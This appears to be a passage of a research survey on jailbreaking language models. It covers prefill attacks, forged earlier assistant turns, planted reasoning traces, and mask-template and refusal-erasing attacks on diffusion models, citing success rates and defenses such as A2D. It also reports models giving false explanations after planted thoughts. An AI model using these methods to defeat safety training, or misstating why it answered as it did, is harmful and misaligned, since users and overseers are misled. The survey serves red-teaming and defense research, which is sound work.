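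*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reuses the 23 strategies and measures the effect of a prefill by subtracting the model's ordinary compliance rate from its rate with the prefill. A model that complies with everything would score zero, so the score can't be used to judge overall safety without the ordinary rate.

### Sockpuppetting

Some small models can be attacked successfully with far fewer than 23 strategies. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three simple openings on each of 100 harmful requests and counted a success if any of the three worked. The attack succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Without the attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen3-8B was the least likely to comply without the attack, yet it was the easiest to attack, much like model A in the toy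 example.

The wording and layout of the opening made a large difference. On Qwen3-8B, the standard agreement worked on 61% of requests, while another of the three openings worked on 98% by itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, that opening was no better than the standard one. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a model may reject an opening that is too unlike its usual style. They recommend testing defences against a range of prefills, since a model that resists the standard phrase may fail on a small variation of it.

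Gemma-7B behaved more like model B. It often continued from the planted opening and then broke off to refuse, sometimes so abruptly that the reply made little sense. The other two models also did this, but apparently less often.

The name "sockpuppetting" refers to a second attack in the same paper, which takes more compute. It runs a GCG-style search but puts the resulting string in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. The strongest version succeeded on 71 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, up to 64 percentage points more than the paper's GCG baseline. Much of this advantage arose because the two attacks aimed for different agreeing phrases, not because of the string's position. When the researchers gave both attacks the same phrase, the difference nearly disappeared on Gemma and Llama, and a clear gap remained only on Qwen.

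The search took about 119 hours of GPU time for the three models, compared with about 7 hours for the whole experiment with simple openings. The simple openings still did better on Llama and Qwen, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis consider them the more pressing threat.

### Forging an earlier turn

An attacker can also forge an earlier assistant turn instead of the start of the current reply. The request then includes an invented history $h$, with assistant text that the model never wrote, and the model samples its first token from $P_M(y_1 \mid h, x)$. Unlike with a prefill, the model can still refuse at the first word, so the forged history has to make refusal less likely. In the toy example, this would mean lowering the 99% instead of skipping it. The method matters for hosted models because several providers that reject prefills still let customers write earlier assistant messages.

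In Microsoft's version, called the context compliance attack, the forged turn briefly discusses a sensitive subject and offers more detail, and the attacker then accepts the offer. Russinovich and Salem tried this on 11 tasks, with up to five attempts each, and checked the replies by hand (*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, 2025). Most of the models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, complied with most of the tasks. Both Llama 3.1 models complied with all 11, while both Llama-2 models resisted them all.

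The paper doesn't report how often the models complied with plain requests, so the results can't show how much the forged turn increased compliance. The more dangerous tasks are better evidence than tasks such as a rant full of swearing or a story with a violent fight, which a model might write anyway.

Microsoft's blog post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) attributes the attack's success to interfaces that accept the customer's version of the conversation with little checking. It lists Copilot and ChatGPT as not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers. This doesn't protect developers' access to the same models, and GPT-4.5 and o1 both complied with some of the tasks.

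Meng, Zhang and colleagues (*Dialogue Injection Attack*, 2025) used forged history to imitate a prefill on models that do not accept one. They put the beginning of a harmful answer in an earlier assistant turn and asked the model to continue. With one try per request, this worked on 57% of requests to Llama-3-8B and none to its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that developers may have fixed this weakness.

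Another method from the same paper did better on the newer model. It gives the model a harmless task first, so that the harmful answer comes later in the reply. This succeeded on 65% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 53% for GPT-4o. The researchers had noticed that the model assigned a higher probability to the opening of a harmful answer when harmless text came before it, as expected if alignment is shallow. A newer version of the same automatic judge put the GPT-4o figure at 74%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

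### Is it the agreement or the content that matters?

Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of forged history in *Response Attack*. They had a helper model rewrite each harmful request in milder terms, answer it and add a follow-up question asking for something further. The target model received all this as an existing conversation. Across eight models, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of requests when the researchers could try up to three conversations for each, and on about 79% with only one. They then removed or changed parts of the conversation to see which mattered.

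| What the target model received | Average success, one try |
|---|---|
| Rewritten request, forged answer, follow-up | 78.7% |
| Forged answer and follow-up only | 75.6% |
| The same three parts as plain text in one user message | 74.8% |
| Original request, forged answer, follow-up | 57.2% |
| Rewritten request alone | 48.5% |
| Rewritten request, bare agreement, follow-up | 40.5% |

A forged turn that only agreed to help was less effective than no forged turn, possibly because the follow-up question asked about an answer that wasn't there. Still, the gap between 40.5% and 78.7% suggests that harmful material in the conversation does more to get a model to continue than a promise to help. The FAR.AI results for generic prefills also suggest this.

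The attack also worked almost as well when the researchers put everything into a single user message with no labels showing who wrote what. The model's trust in its own earlier statements therefore can't be the main reason it complies, and a system that verified every assistant turn would not detect this version of the attack.

Miao and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4o, the judge, gave it the highest of five harm scores. But in the strongest version of the attack, the forged turn contained a full harmful answer, so the attacker had to already have one. The replies shared little wording with that answer, but this doesn't show that they contained new information. The version that supplied only an outline better indicates what an attacker could gain, and it succeeded on 73.3% of requests with one try.

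## What happens when the reasoning trace is edited?

A reasoning trace might make a model easier to mislead, because the answer depends on the trace and an attacker who can write to it can plant text there. The trace might also protect the model by giving it a chance to catch a mistake before it answers. Researchers have tested both possibilities on ordinary questions, checking whether the answer is still correct, and on harmful requests, checking whether the model still refuses.

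### Do models repair damaged reasoning?

On ordinary questions, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They chose mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models had already solved, so that wrong answers would come mainly from the edits. They cut each trace off about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, made one of seven edits there, and had the same model carry on:

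- adding a correct step written by another model
- paraphrasing everything so far
- filling the last step with random characters until it was unreadable
- replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- replacing the last step with the start of a train of thought about something else

The model continued each edited trace eight times. The main measure was the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models scored close to 100% for most edits. Early edits tended to do more damage, perhaps because the trace contained less correct work to return to. Larger models generally recovered better.

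The gap between large and small models was widest when errors were repeated. On logic problems, after one wrong step 30% of the way through the reasoning, QwQ-32B still reached the right answer in 99.8% of continuations, compared with 63.4% for the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right, but the smallest model fell to 45.6%. The smallest model may have solved some of these problems by luck when they were selected, in which case its scores exaggerate the damage.

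Recovery depended much more on which model continued a trace than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued edited traces from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on only 67% when continuing traces from QwQ-32B, hardly better than its 65% with its own traces.

### The role of doubt

After an edit, the models often wrote remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had another model check the next 20 sentences for doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was only slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer, so expressing doubt did not guarantee recovery.

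The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It kept the content of the reasoning but removed most of the hedging, leaving doubt in only 7% of sentences, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces as a result, and the paraphrase caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Some of the loss may have come from faulty paraphrases, because an automatic judge found that 2% to 8% of sampled paraphrases were not equivalent to the original.

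If doubt helps models recover, prompting it should improve their results. The researchers tested this on the logic problems by adding the single word "Wait" after each edit. It raised the share of problems solved by about a percentage point or less after a wrong step, but by 20.5 points after an unrelated thought near the start. A prompt to stop and reconsider therefore seems most useful when the model has lost track of the question altogether. (The researchers suggest training models to do this without the prompt.)

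Recovery also takes extra reasoning. When the Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, the models' traces were 53% to 665% longer than the originals, not counting the inserted text. An attacker could therefore make an answer slower and more expensive without making it wrong.

### Why did larger models sometimes do worse?

In an earlier study, *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much weaker recovery. They replaced the beginning of a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere, such as reasoning about a completely different question, then let the model continue reasoning so it could change course. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value.

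When shown a question with irrelevant reasoning and asked about it, the models usually identified the reasoning as belonging to another question, and the larger models almost always did. But when the same text appeared as the start of their own reasoning, they tended to continue it.

Short irrelevant text hurt larger models more than smaller ones. Yang and colleagues tested five models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs). When given the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern.

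The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, the model had continued the irrelevant reasoning. It had checked its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but that work was on the wrong question. Adding a sentence that prompted the model to think again helped only a little when the planted reasoning was irrelevant. It helped more when the planted reasoning contained errors or addressed a slightly altered version of the question, though accuracy stayed far below normal.

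Both studies used several of the same distilled models, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the edits. Even the earliest edits by von Recum and colleagues usually left some of the model's own work on the right question in place, and their unrelated thought was a single sentence. Yang and colleagues left the model with no earlier reasoning of its own. The later study also contains a hint of the same weakness, since unrelated thoughts especially disrupted EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of its largest models.

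To recover from an edit, a model also needs a chance to keep reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on questions they answered using supplied documents. The researchers edited the reasoning before the answer stage but left the documents available. When they replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an unhelpful paragraph, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and the question set. When they instead deleted the step closest to the supporting evidence, only 5% to 16% became wrong. At the answer stage, the models evidently relied more on the stated conclusion than on any one step behind it.

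However, the final answer doesn't always follow the reasoning trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases in which the reasoning stayed wrong to the end but the final answer was right, much like the silent bypass that Jia and Mu observed.

### Do models acknowledge a planted thought?

The experiments described so far used questions with a correct answer that the model could work out again. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used questions with no single correct answer, such as a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers chose 50 questions for which models nearly always included one particular item in their answers, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists question.

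The researchers then used thought injection, inserting text that the model takes for its own reasoning. They planted a thought with an instruction to leave out the usual item and a reason for doing so. The reason was hatred of humans in the extreme version and, in the plausible version, a mild objection such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. Three models answered each question 100 times without a planted thought and 100 times with each version, for 45,000 replies in total. The researchers also asked why the item was missing.

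| Model | Included the item, no planted thought | Included it, extreme reason | Included it, plausible reason | Acknowledged extreme reason | Acknowledged plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted thoughts clearly changed the answers. The models rarely acknowledged the extreme reason and often gave an unrelated one instead, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields. They acknowledged the plausible reasons more often, and Qwen3-235B did so most of the time.

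Hao and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the model gave the planted reason and presented it as part of its own decision. The paper is inconsistent about whether they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing or after all 30,000 altered replies. If they asked every time, the acknowledgement rates are too low, because they include replies that the planted thought hadn't changed. This could have lowered the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which still included the item in 44% of lists after a plausible reason. It can't explain the 1% acknowledgement rate for Qwen3-8B, which rarely included the item after an extreme reason.

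In a small case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put the same extreme instruction in three places, and its location affected how the model explained the resulting omission. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user and said so when asked. When it was in the system prompt, the model privately attributed the omission to "the assistant's think section" in its reasoning. When it was in the reasoning trace, the model called the omission its own decision. In the last two cases, the model gave the user a false explanation. It had been told in its system prompt that the user could not see its reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep the reason private.

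It is unclear whether the models were hiding the reason or just producing a plausible-sounding explanation. In Qwen3-8B, internal activity during the false explanations correlated with patterns associated with sycophancy and, less strongly, dishonesty. The reported correlations are the highest for any item, not averages, and they don't establish that the model intended to deceive.

### False explanations after a hidden edit

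Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, also found false explanations, but the edit was in a different place. Ou changed the model's internal activations while it was reading the prompt, and left both the prompt and the reasoning trace alone. This requires direct access to the running model. For selected layers $\ell$ and the last few prompt positions $t$, the edit was

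$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + v^{(\ell)},$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the model's internal state and $v^{(\ell)}$ is a pattern recorded while the same model prepared to write about another topic. The edit stopped once the model had read the prompt, so any later effect presumably came through the cached keys and values.

A model asked for a haiku about a cellphone might then reason and write about a quark. A switch like this happened in 95 of 96 replies from the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably. When Ou asked six models to repeat the request word for word, they gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Even when Ou added a sentence to the prompt naming the true topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone.

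The model sometimes invented a story in its reasoning trace to explain the conflict. In one trace, it concluded that the user had asked for a poem about a quark and then corrected the topic to antibiotics, though the user had never mentioned antibiotics. In a 7-billion-parameter model, such stories appeared in 29% of the traces that followed a warning, and in 46% when the warning named the true topic. Otherwise, the model usually just asserted the wrong topic.

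Ou also tested that model with a visible written request for the wrong topic instead of the hidden edit. When a warning named the right topic, the model followed the warning in six of eight cases. The persistence Ou found may therefore be specific to hidden edits, and it is weak evidence of how firmly a model would stick to a planted sentence. In both studies the model often gave a false explanation for its answer, so asking a model to explain a strange answer is a poor way to detect tampering.

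### Can forged reasoning unlock a refused request?

An attacker trying to get past a refusal wants the model to continue from the forged reasoning as if it were genuine. Brůna and colleagues tested whether this works when the answer has no supplied opening, opens with a generic agreement to help, or opens with an agreement that names the topic. They tried each version with and without forged reasoning. Across 100 harmful requests and three models, this gave 1,800 test cases, each attempted once.

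An older model without safety training wrote the forged reasoning, a step-by-step plan for each request. Every plan ended with the same statement that the model was ready to answer, which was meant to discourage further reasoning. DeepSeek received the plan in a real reasoning field, while the other two models received it in an imitation reasoning block.

| Model | Forged reasoning? | No prefill | Generic prefill | Prefill naming the topic |
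|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No | 1% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Yes | 1% | 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0% | 19% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 0% | 65% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The forged reasoning by itself had almost no effect on any of the models. Combined with a generic prefill, it raised the success rate from 19% to 65% on DeepSeek and from 78% to 99% on Gemini. Claude's rate never exceeded 1%.

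Brůna and colleagues explain this by looking at the boundary where the forged text stops and the model starts writing freely. Write $\hat{r}$ for the forged reasoning and $\hat{a}_{1:k}$ for the prefill. With forged reasoning alone, the model chooses the first token of its answer from

$$P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{r}).$$

The reasoning has ended with a complete sentence, so many continuations are possible, including the refusals that the model learned in safety training. With a prefill as well, the model's first free choice comes from

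$$P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{r}, \hat{a}_{1:k}).$$

The generic prefill ends mid-sentence, after a promise to help. A refusal would be an odd way to finish that sentence, and the forged plan gives the model content to finish it with.

The Gemini results fit this account well. The imitation reasoning block, which was in the same answer text as the prefill, succeeded on 1% of requests by itself and on 99% when the unfinished sentence followed it. How the forged text ended seems to have mattered more than which field it was in.

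The researchers did not, however, measure token probabilities or test forged reasoning that stopped mid-sentence. An unfinished sentence may not be essential, since the most successful strategy in the FAR.AI study, an imitation system message, ends with a complete sentence in the published example.

The plans may also make the combined attack look more useful than it is, because a model that complied could have been expanding on a harmful plan the attacker already had. Scoring only the model's own text doesn't show how much of it was new. Miao and colleagues' forged conversations raise the same problem.

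### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

The near-zero results for forged reasoning alone seem to conflict with those of Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, who usually placed their prefills at the start of the reasoning stage. These attacks often succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3 models without any prefill in the answer.

The two teams defined a successful attack differently. In the FAR.AI study, successful attacks on these models typically produced harmful text almost entirely within the reasoning stage, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted such replies as successes for the attacker because the reasoning already contained detailed material, often step-by-step instructions or working code. A judge that saw only the final answer would have counted them as failures.

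The better count depends on who can read the reasoning. Someone running an open-weight model sees all of it, so a refusal at the end comes too late. On a hosted service that hides the reasoning, the customer would see only the refusal.

The forged text also ended at different points in the two studies. Struppek and colleagues planted the opening of a line of reasoning, which the model continued. Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished plan and tried to prevent further reasoning, so the model next had to start its answer, a point where models have been heavily trained to refuse.

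The number of attempts also matters. The FAR.AI team made 115 attempts per request, while Brůna and colleagues made one. A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 115 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The near-zero results show that forged reasoning was unreliable in a single attempt, but a persistent attacker might do much better.

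The success rates in the table leave out partial successes, which Brůna and colleagues' judge put in a separate category. These are replies that gave more than one sentence of harmful material before the model stopped. With a generic prefill and no forged reasoning, 22% of DeepSeek's replies were partial successes. Counting them would raise its success rate from 19% to 41%, and adding forged reasoning would then increase the rate by 27 points instead of 46. Claude's highest rate would be 9% instead of 1%. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models under test. One of the researchers rescored 100 of its replies by hand and agreed with 92% of the ratings.

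Yang and colleagues counted results in yet another way. They asked models a harmless question and planted a harmful one in the reasoning, along with a short prompt to answer it. They counted a refusal as successful resistance, even though it meant that the planted question had already distracted the model from the user's question. Some models answered the harmful question without any prefill in the answer, so forged reasoning alone sometimes works.

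The smallest model in each of the three families was the most resistant. When the researchers put the harmful question in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek-R1 distillations resisted better than the smaller ones. Good results against harmful requests from users may therefore not carry over to harmful thoughts. (Whether an outsider could plant such a thought through a document or message is a separate question.)

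### Editing the reasoning or skipping it

GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently from the other models in the FAR.AI study. When Struppek and colleagues planted their 23 general strategies in its reasoning stage, at least one attempt succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually wrote a brief note on why the request was not allowed and then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and put the prefill at the start of the answer, at least one attempt succeeded on 99% or more of requests. The model seems to depend on its reasoning stage to decide whether to refuse, and skipping that stage removes the decision.

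Skipping the reasoning also made attacks on some Qwen3 models more reliable. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the best single strategy succeeded on 55.3% of requests when placed in the reasoning stage and 89.4% when placed after an empty reasoning stage. The share of requests on which at least one strategy succeeded was the same in both cases, and close to the maximum. But answers written without reasoning were often less detailed, and some newer Qwen models still reasoned after the marker that was supposed to end the reasoning.

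GPT-OSS's resistance to edited reasoning was also limited. The model usually began its reasoning with a short assessment of whether the request was safe. The researchers wrote a forged assessment in the same style that judged each harmful request acceptable, and this one strategy succeeded on 92.2% of them.

It also produced longer harmful replies, averaging 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies when the reasoning stage was empty. Because the model could still reason, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by only 4.8 percentage points, far less than it usually did when the researchers skipped the reasoning stage. A similar imitation of Qwen3-Next Thinking's own safety reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests, 22.4 percentage points more than the best general strategy. Ending the reasoning immediately after the forged passage raised the success rate to 83.8%.

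## How can a half-denoised output be corrupted, and what stops it?

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so an attacker usually steers it by supplying the text it continues from. A diffusion language model fills in positions throughout the answer over several rounds, so an attacker who can edit the answer between rounds can insert text anywhere in it or erase text the model has already chosen. Most of the evidence comes from two families of open-weight models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion).

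### How masked diffusion works

Suppose a model writes a 128-token answer in 64 rounds, starting with every position masked. In each round, it reads the request and the partly filled answer, then predicts a token for every masked position. The sampler, the program that runs the rounds, keeps two of these predictions, usually the ones the model is most confident in, and discards the rest. After 16 rounds, the answer has 32 filled positions.

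Let $s_t^i$ be the content of position $i$ after $t$ rounds, $\hat{y}^i$ the model's current prediction for that position, and $C_t$ the set of masked positions that the sampler selects. Then

$$s_{t+1}^i = \begin{cases} \hat{y}^i & \text{if } i \in C_t \\ s_t^i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since $C_t$ contains only masked positions, a filled position keeps its token to the end, and that token is called committed. The sampler applies this rule, but nothing in the model's weights enforces it. If another program masks a committed position again, the model predicts a token for it in the next round, as it would for any other masked position.

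The model also has no record of who filled a position. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training, in which software masks a random share of an existing text and the model learns to restore the missing tokens. A half-filled answer that somebody else wrote is therefore a normal input.

### Why do refusals settle early?

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the words "sorry" and "can't" while LLaDA and Dream responded to harmful requests. The models predicted these words most often in the first 8% of rounds (about the first five of 64) and near the beginning of the answer. Singh found that by round 16 of 64, LLaDA had committed an average of 8.5 refusal tokens and Dream 3.1.

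The confidence rule probably explains much of this, because the sampler commits confident predictions first. A model can predict a stock phrase confidently before it has settled anything else about the answer, and 97% of LLaDA's safe replies to one set of harmful requests used the same stock apology.

Safety training also seems to have most of its effect in the early rounds. Jeung and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, as Qi and colleagues had, but did so round by round. The two models' predictions for harmful answers differed a lot in the earliest rounds and much less afterwards. This held whether the sampler filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random.

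A model can predict a refusal and still give an unsafe answer, because its prediction for a token can change until the sampler commits that token. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word had been the top prediction for some opening position, but the model committed such a word in only 4.1%. It committed one in 98% of safe answers. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 rounds before safe answers and 7 before unsafe ones.

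Wang and colleagues then planted a short phrase agreeing to help at various places in the answer before the first round. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer.

| Model | Nothing planted | Planted at the start | Planted halfway | Planted three quarters of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 1.3% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

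Planted text did the most damage at the start of the answer, but on LLaDA it did considerable damage even near the end. By contrast, planting a refusal at the start of answers from LLaDA's base model, which has had no safety training, cut unsafe answers from 86.3% to 7.7%.

### Templates with gaps

DIJA, an attack that Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, gives the model a half-filled answer from the outset. A helper model turns a harmful request into a document with gaps, such as a list with some of its content missing. The attack does not disguise the request. It relies on the sampler treating the attacker's text as committed, so that the model can write only in the gaps. If $M$ is the set of masked positions and $p$ the template, Wen and colleagues write the probability of a finished answer $y$ as

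$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{i \in M} P(y^i \mid p_{\setminus i}) \prod_{i \notin M} \mathbf{1}[y^i = p^i].$$

The second product is zero unless every token outside the gaps stays as the attacker wrote it. The model chooses only the tokens in the first product, and each choice depends on the text around the gap. The first product treats the gaps as independent, which is a simplification because a model that works in several rounds can see what it has already put in the other gaps. The model could still refuse inside a gap, but a refusal would fit badly with the text on both sides.

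A provider can't ban gaps without losing one of the main attractions of these models. People use gap-filling to rewrite part of a document, complete a form or force an answer into a fixed format. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a commercial diffusion model already offers structured output as a set of slots that it fills in parallel, but the paper tests its attack only on public models.

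MaskForge is an adaptive version of the template attack. It keeps a library of document structures that have worked, picks one suited to each new request and adds to the library when it succeeds. Its success rate averaged 79.3% across five models and three sets of requests. It outperformed DIJA most on LLaDA 2.0-mini, a newer model with stronger safety training, where it succeeded on 78.0% of one set and DIJA on 20.7%. DIJA's low success rate there is therefore weak evidence that the model resists template attacks in general.

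Scoring a template attack raises the same problem as scoring a prefill, because the attacker wrote part of the finished text. Ma and colleagues found that success was higher when the template left most of the text to the model (79%) than when it supplied most of it (62%), so the attacker's own words can't account for the result. The problem is harder to dismiss for the October 2026 attack in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, because the attacker already has a harmful answer before the diffusion model writes anything. The attack gets that answer from an ordinary language model, masks most of it, along with any openly harmful words that remain, and has a diffusion model fill in the masked parts.

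Researchers disagree about how much access these attacks need. Ma and colleagues call DIJA a black-box attack, meaning an outsider could run it with text alone. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as white-box because the attacker decides where the masks go. Which label fits depends on the interface. A template inside the user's message is ordinary input, but one written into the answer before the first denoising round is closer to a prefill, because the sampler then starts from a state it did not produce.

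### Planting text midway

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, tested later changes. They had LLaDA fill 128 positions in 128 rounds, one token per round. At a chosen round, they replaced the model's predicted answer with a harmful one written by a model without safety training, then let the sampler mask most of it again as usual. A change at round 1 left about one planted token, and a change at round 16 left about 16, scattered through the answer.

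With no attack, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 2% of 100 requests. A change at round 1 raised this to 17%, at round 4 to 44%, and at round 16 to 89%. Yamabe and Sakuma call this the priming vulnerability. They trace it to safety training that always starts from a fully masked answer and so never teaches the model to return to a refusal from a state that already contains harmful words.

Later changes also planted more text and left the model fewer rounds to recover, so the rising figures don't show that a late round is more dangerous in itself. By round 32, about a quarter of the answer came from the attacker, and GPT-4o judged the finished text with those words still in it. Singh varied only the round, using the same short opening each time and erasing whatever the model had written there. Success stayed between 82% and 92% from round 4 to round 48 of 64, which suggests that the amount of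 planted text explains much of the rise.

An attacker who can't write to the state can exploit the same weakness through the prompt. GCG searches for a string that makes a model likely to comply. It is hard to run on a diffusion model because the sampler can fill in an answer in an enormous number of ways. Yamabe and Sakuma simplified the search by looking only for a string that makes the harmful answer likely in the first round. This succeeded on 58% of requests to LLaDA and took about a twentieth as long as a version that estimated the probability over the whole process, which succeeded on 20%.

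### Does denoising correct itself?

He et al. see the repeated denoising rounds as a source of safety. When they ran the GCG attack on LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with extra preference training, words agreeing to the request often appeared in early predictions but were later replaced by a refusal. The attack succeeded on only 16% of requests, compared with about 50% in published results for Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

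They express this as an assumption about the distance $D$ of an answer from safety, meaning the probability that it is unsafe. With $n$ rounds left to run, they suppose that

$$D_{n-1} \le \alpha_n D_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_n < 1.$$

If $\alpha_n$ were 0.9 in every round, even a state certain to be unsafe would have less than a 1% chance of remaining unsafe after 48 more rounds.

The tampering experiments don't fit this pattern. Singh's attack at round 16 left 48 rounds for correction, yet most answers were still harmful. The results probably differ because He and colleagues watched predictions, which the model can revise, whereas a planted token counts as committed. He and colleagues' low figure for GCG may also reflect a poor search. On the same LLaDA-1.5 model, Yamabe and Sakuma got 12.5% with the whole-process version and 49.5% with the first-round version.

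He and colleagues themselves found an exception that needs no access to the state. When an attacker placed a harmful request inside a harmless-looking document for the model to complete, the estimated distance stayed high throughout. The attack worked on open models and on Google's closed model, Gemini Diffusion.

### Erasing a refusal

Singh's attack, TrajHijack (April 2026), targets a refusal that the model has already committed. The sampler runs normally for the first quarter of the rounds. The attacker then masks the opening of the answer again, overwrites part of it with a short agreement to help, and lets the sampler continue. The main experiment tested LLaDA on 159 harmful requests, generating answers of 128 positions in 64 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

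| Change to LLaDA's half-finished answer | Success |
|---|---|
| Erase the opening, write nothing | 4.4% |
| Write a topic-based agreement, erase nothing else | 5.7% |
| Do both (main results) | 76.1% |
| Do both (comparison of different openings) | 27.7% |
| Do both, with a general agreement | 95.0% |

When Singh only erased the opening, the model wrote almost the same refusal again. Writing only the agreement left later refusal words in place, and the model usually followed them. Doing both removed the refusal and gave the model something else to continue. Results on LLaDA-1.5 (74.2%) and Dream (81.8%) were similar to the main result.

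Singh's description of the vulnerability as "irreducibly two-component" holds only once a refusal is in place. Wang and colleagues planted their agreement before the first round, when there was no refusal to erase, and this alone succeeded on 93.9% of requests. An attacker who controls the sampler from the start therefore has little need for erasure. TrajHijack matters more as evidence about defenses, because it shows that a refusal lasts only as long as the sampler keeps it in place.

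The attack is also not clearly stronger than an ordinary prefill. Singh gave the same kind of opening to Llama-3.1-8B, which writes from left to right, and 72.3% of requests succeeded, though the diffusion model produced more answers with the highest harm rating. Requests about chemical and biological harm succeeded least often, at 42.1%, but there were only 19 of them.

The two figures for topic-based agreements, 76.1% and 27.7%, are hard to reconcile. Both come from the same model, the same 159 requests and the same answer length, and both use openings of at most 12 tokens that a simple rule built from the request. Singh attributes the lower figure to openings that the rule cut off awkwardly, but the main experiment seems to have used the same rule. A single general-purpose opening, which the paper describes as comparable to the full set, scored 21.4%. Until someone explains the gap, 76.1%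 is best read as one result from a method that is very sensitive to details. This affects the defense comparison below, which uses 76.1% as its baseline.

### Was it the first attack of its kind?

In the April 2026 paper, Singh describes TrajHijack as the first attack to act on the denoising process itself. Yamabe and Sakuma had already planted text between rounds in October 2025, and Singh acknowledges that their attack assumes the same access as TrajHijack. Singh counts PAD, a 2025 attack, as an attack on the input, but He and colleagues describe it as manipulating the model's scores during denoising.

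In a later abstract, Singh narrows the claim, calling TrajHijack the first attack to break the rule about committed tokens without using gradients, and concedes that the earlier work also acts on the process. Singh still writes that the earlier work needs GCG, which is true of Yamabe and Sakuma's prompt-based attack, but their midway attack needed only a harmful answer to plant. What TrajHijack adds is deliberately erasing a refusal.

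### A defense that may worsen another attack

A2D, a defense by Jeung and colleagues, teaches a model to stop when the surrounding text is harmful. Training masks part of a harmful answer and rewards the model for filling every gap with the end-of-text token. The amount of masking varies at random, so the model learns to stop both early and late in denoising.

On LLaDA, A2D cut the success rate of DIJA from 82.9% to 1.3% and that of ordinary prefills from 69.6% to 1.9%. Even when only one sentence of a harmful answer was missing, the model almost never filled it in. It still answered short, harmless questions that sound dangerous. On 70 longer requests of that kind, LLaDA answered fewer than before (47.1%, down from 55.7%), while LLaDA-1.5 answered more.

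A2D's protection looks weaker when another group replicates it. Ma and colleagues trained their own copy of A2D on Dream, and DIJA still succeeded on 26% of requests, whereas Jeung and colleagues report 0%. MaskForge succeeded on 85%.

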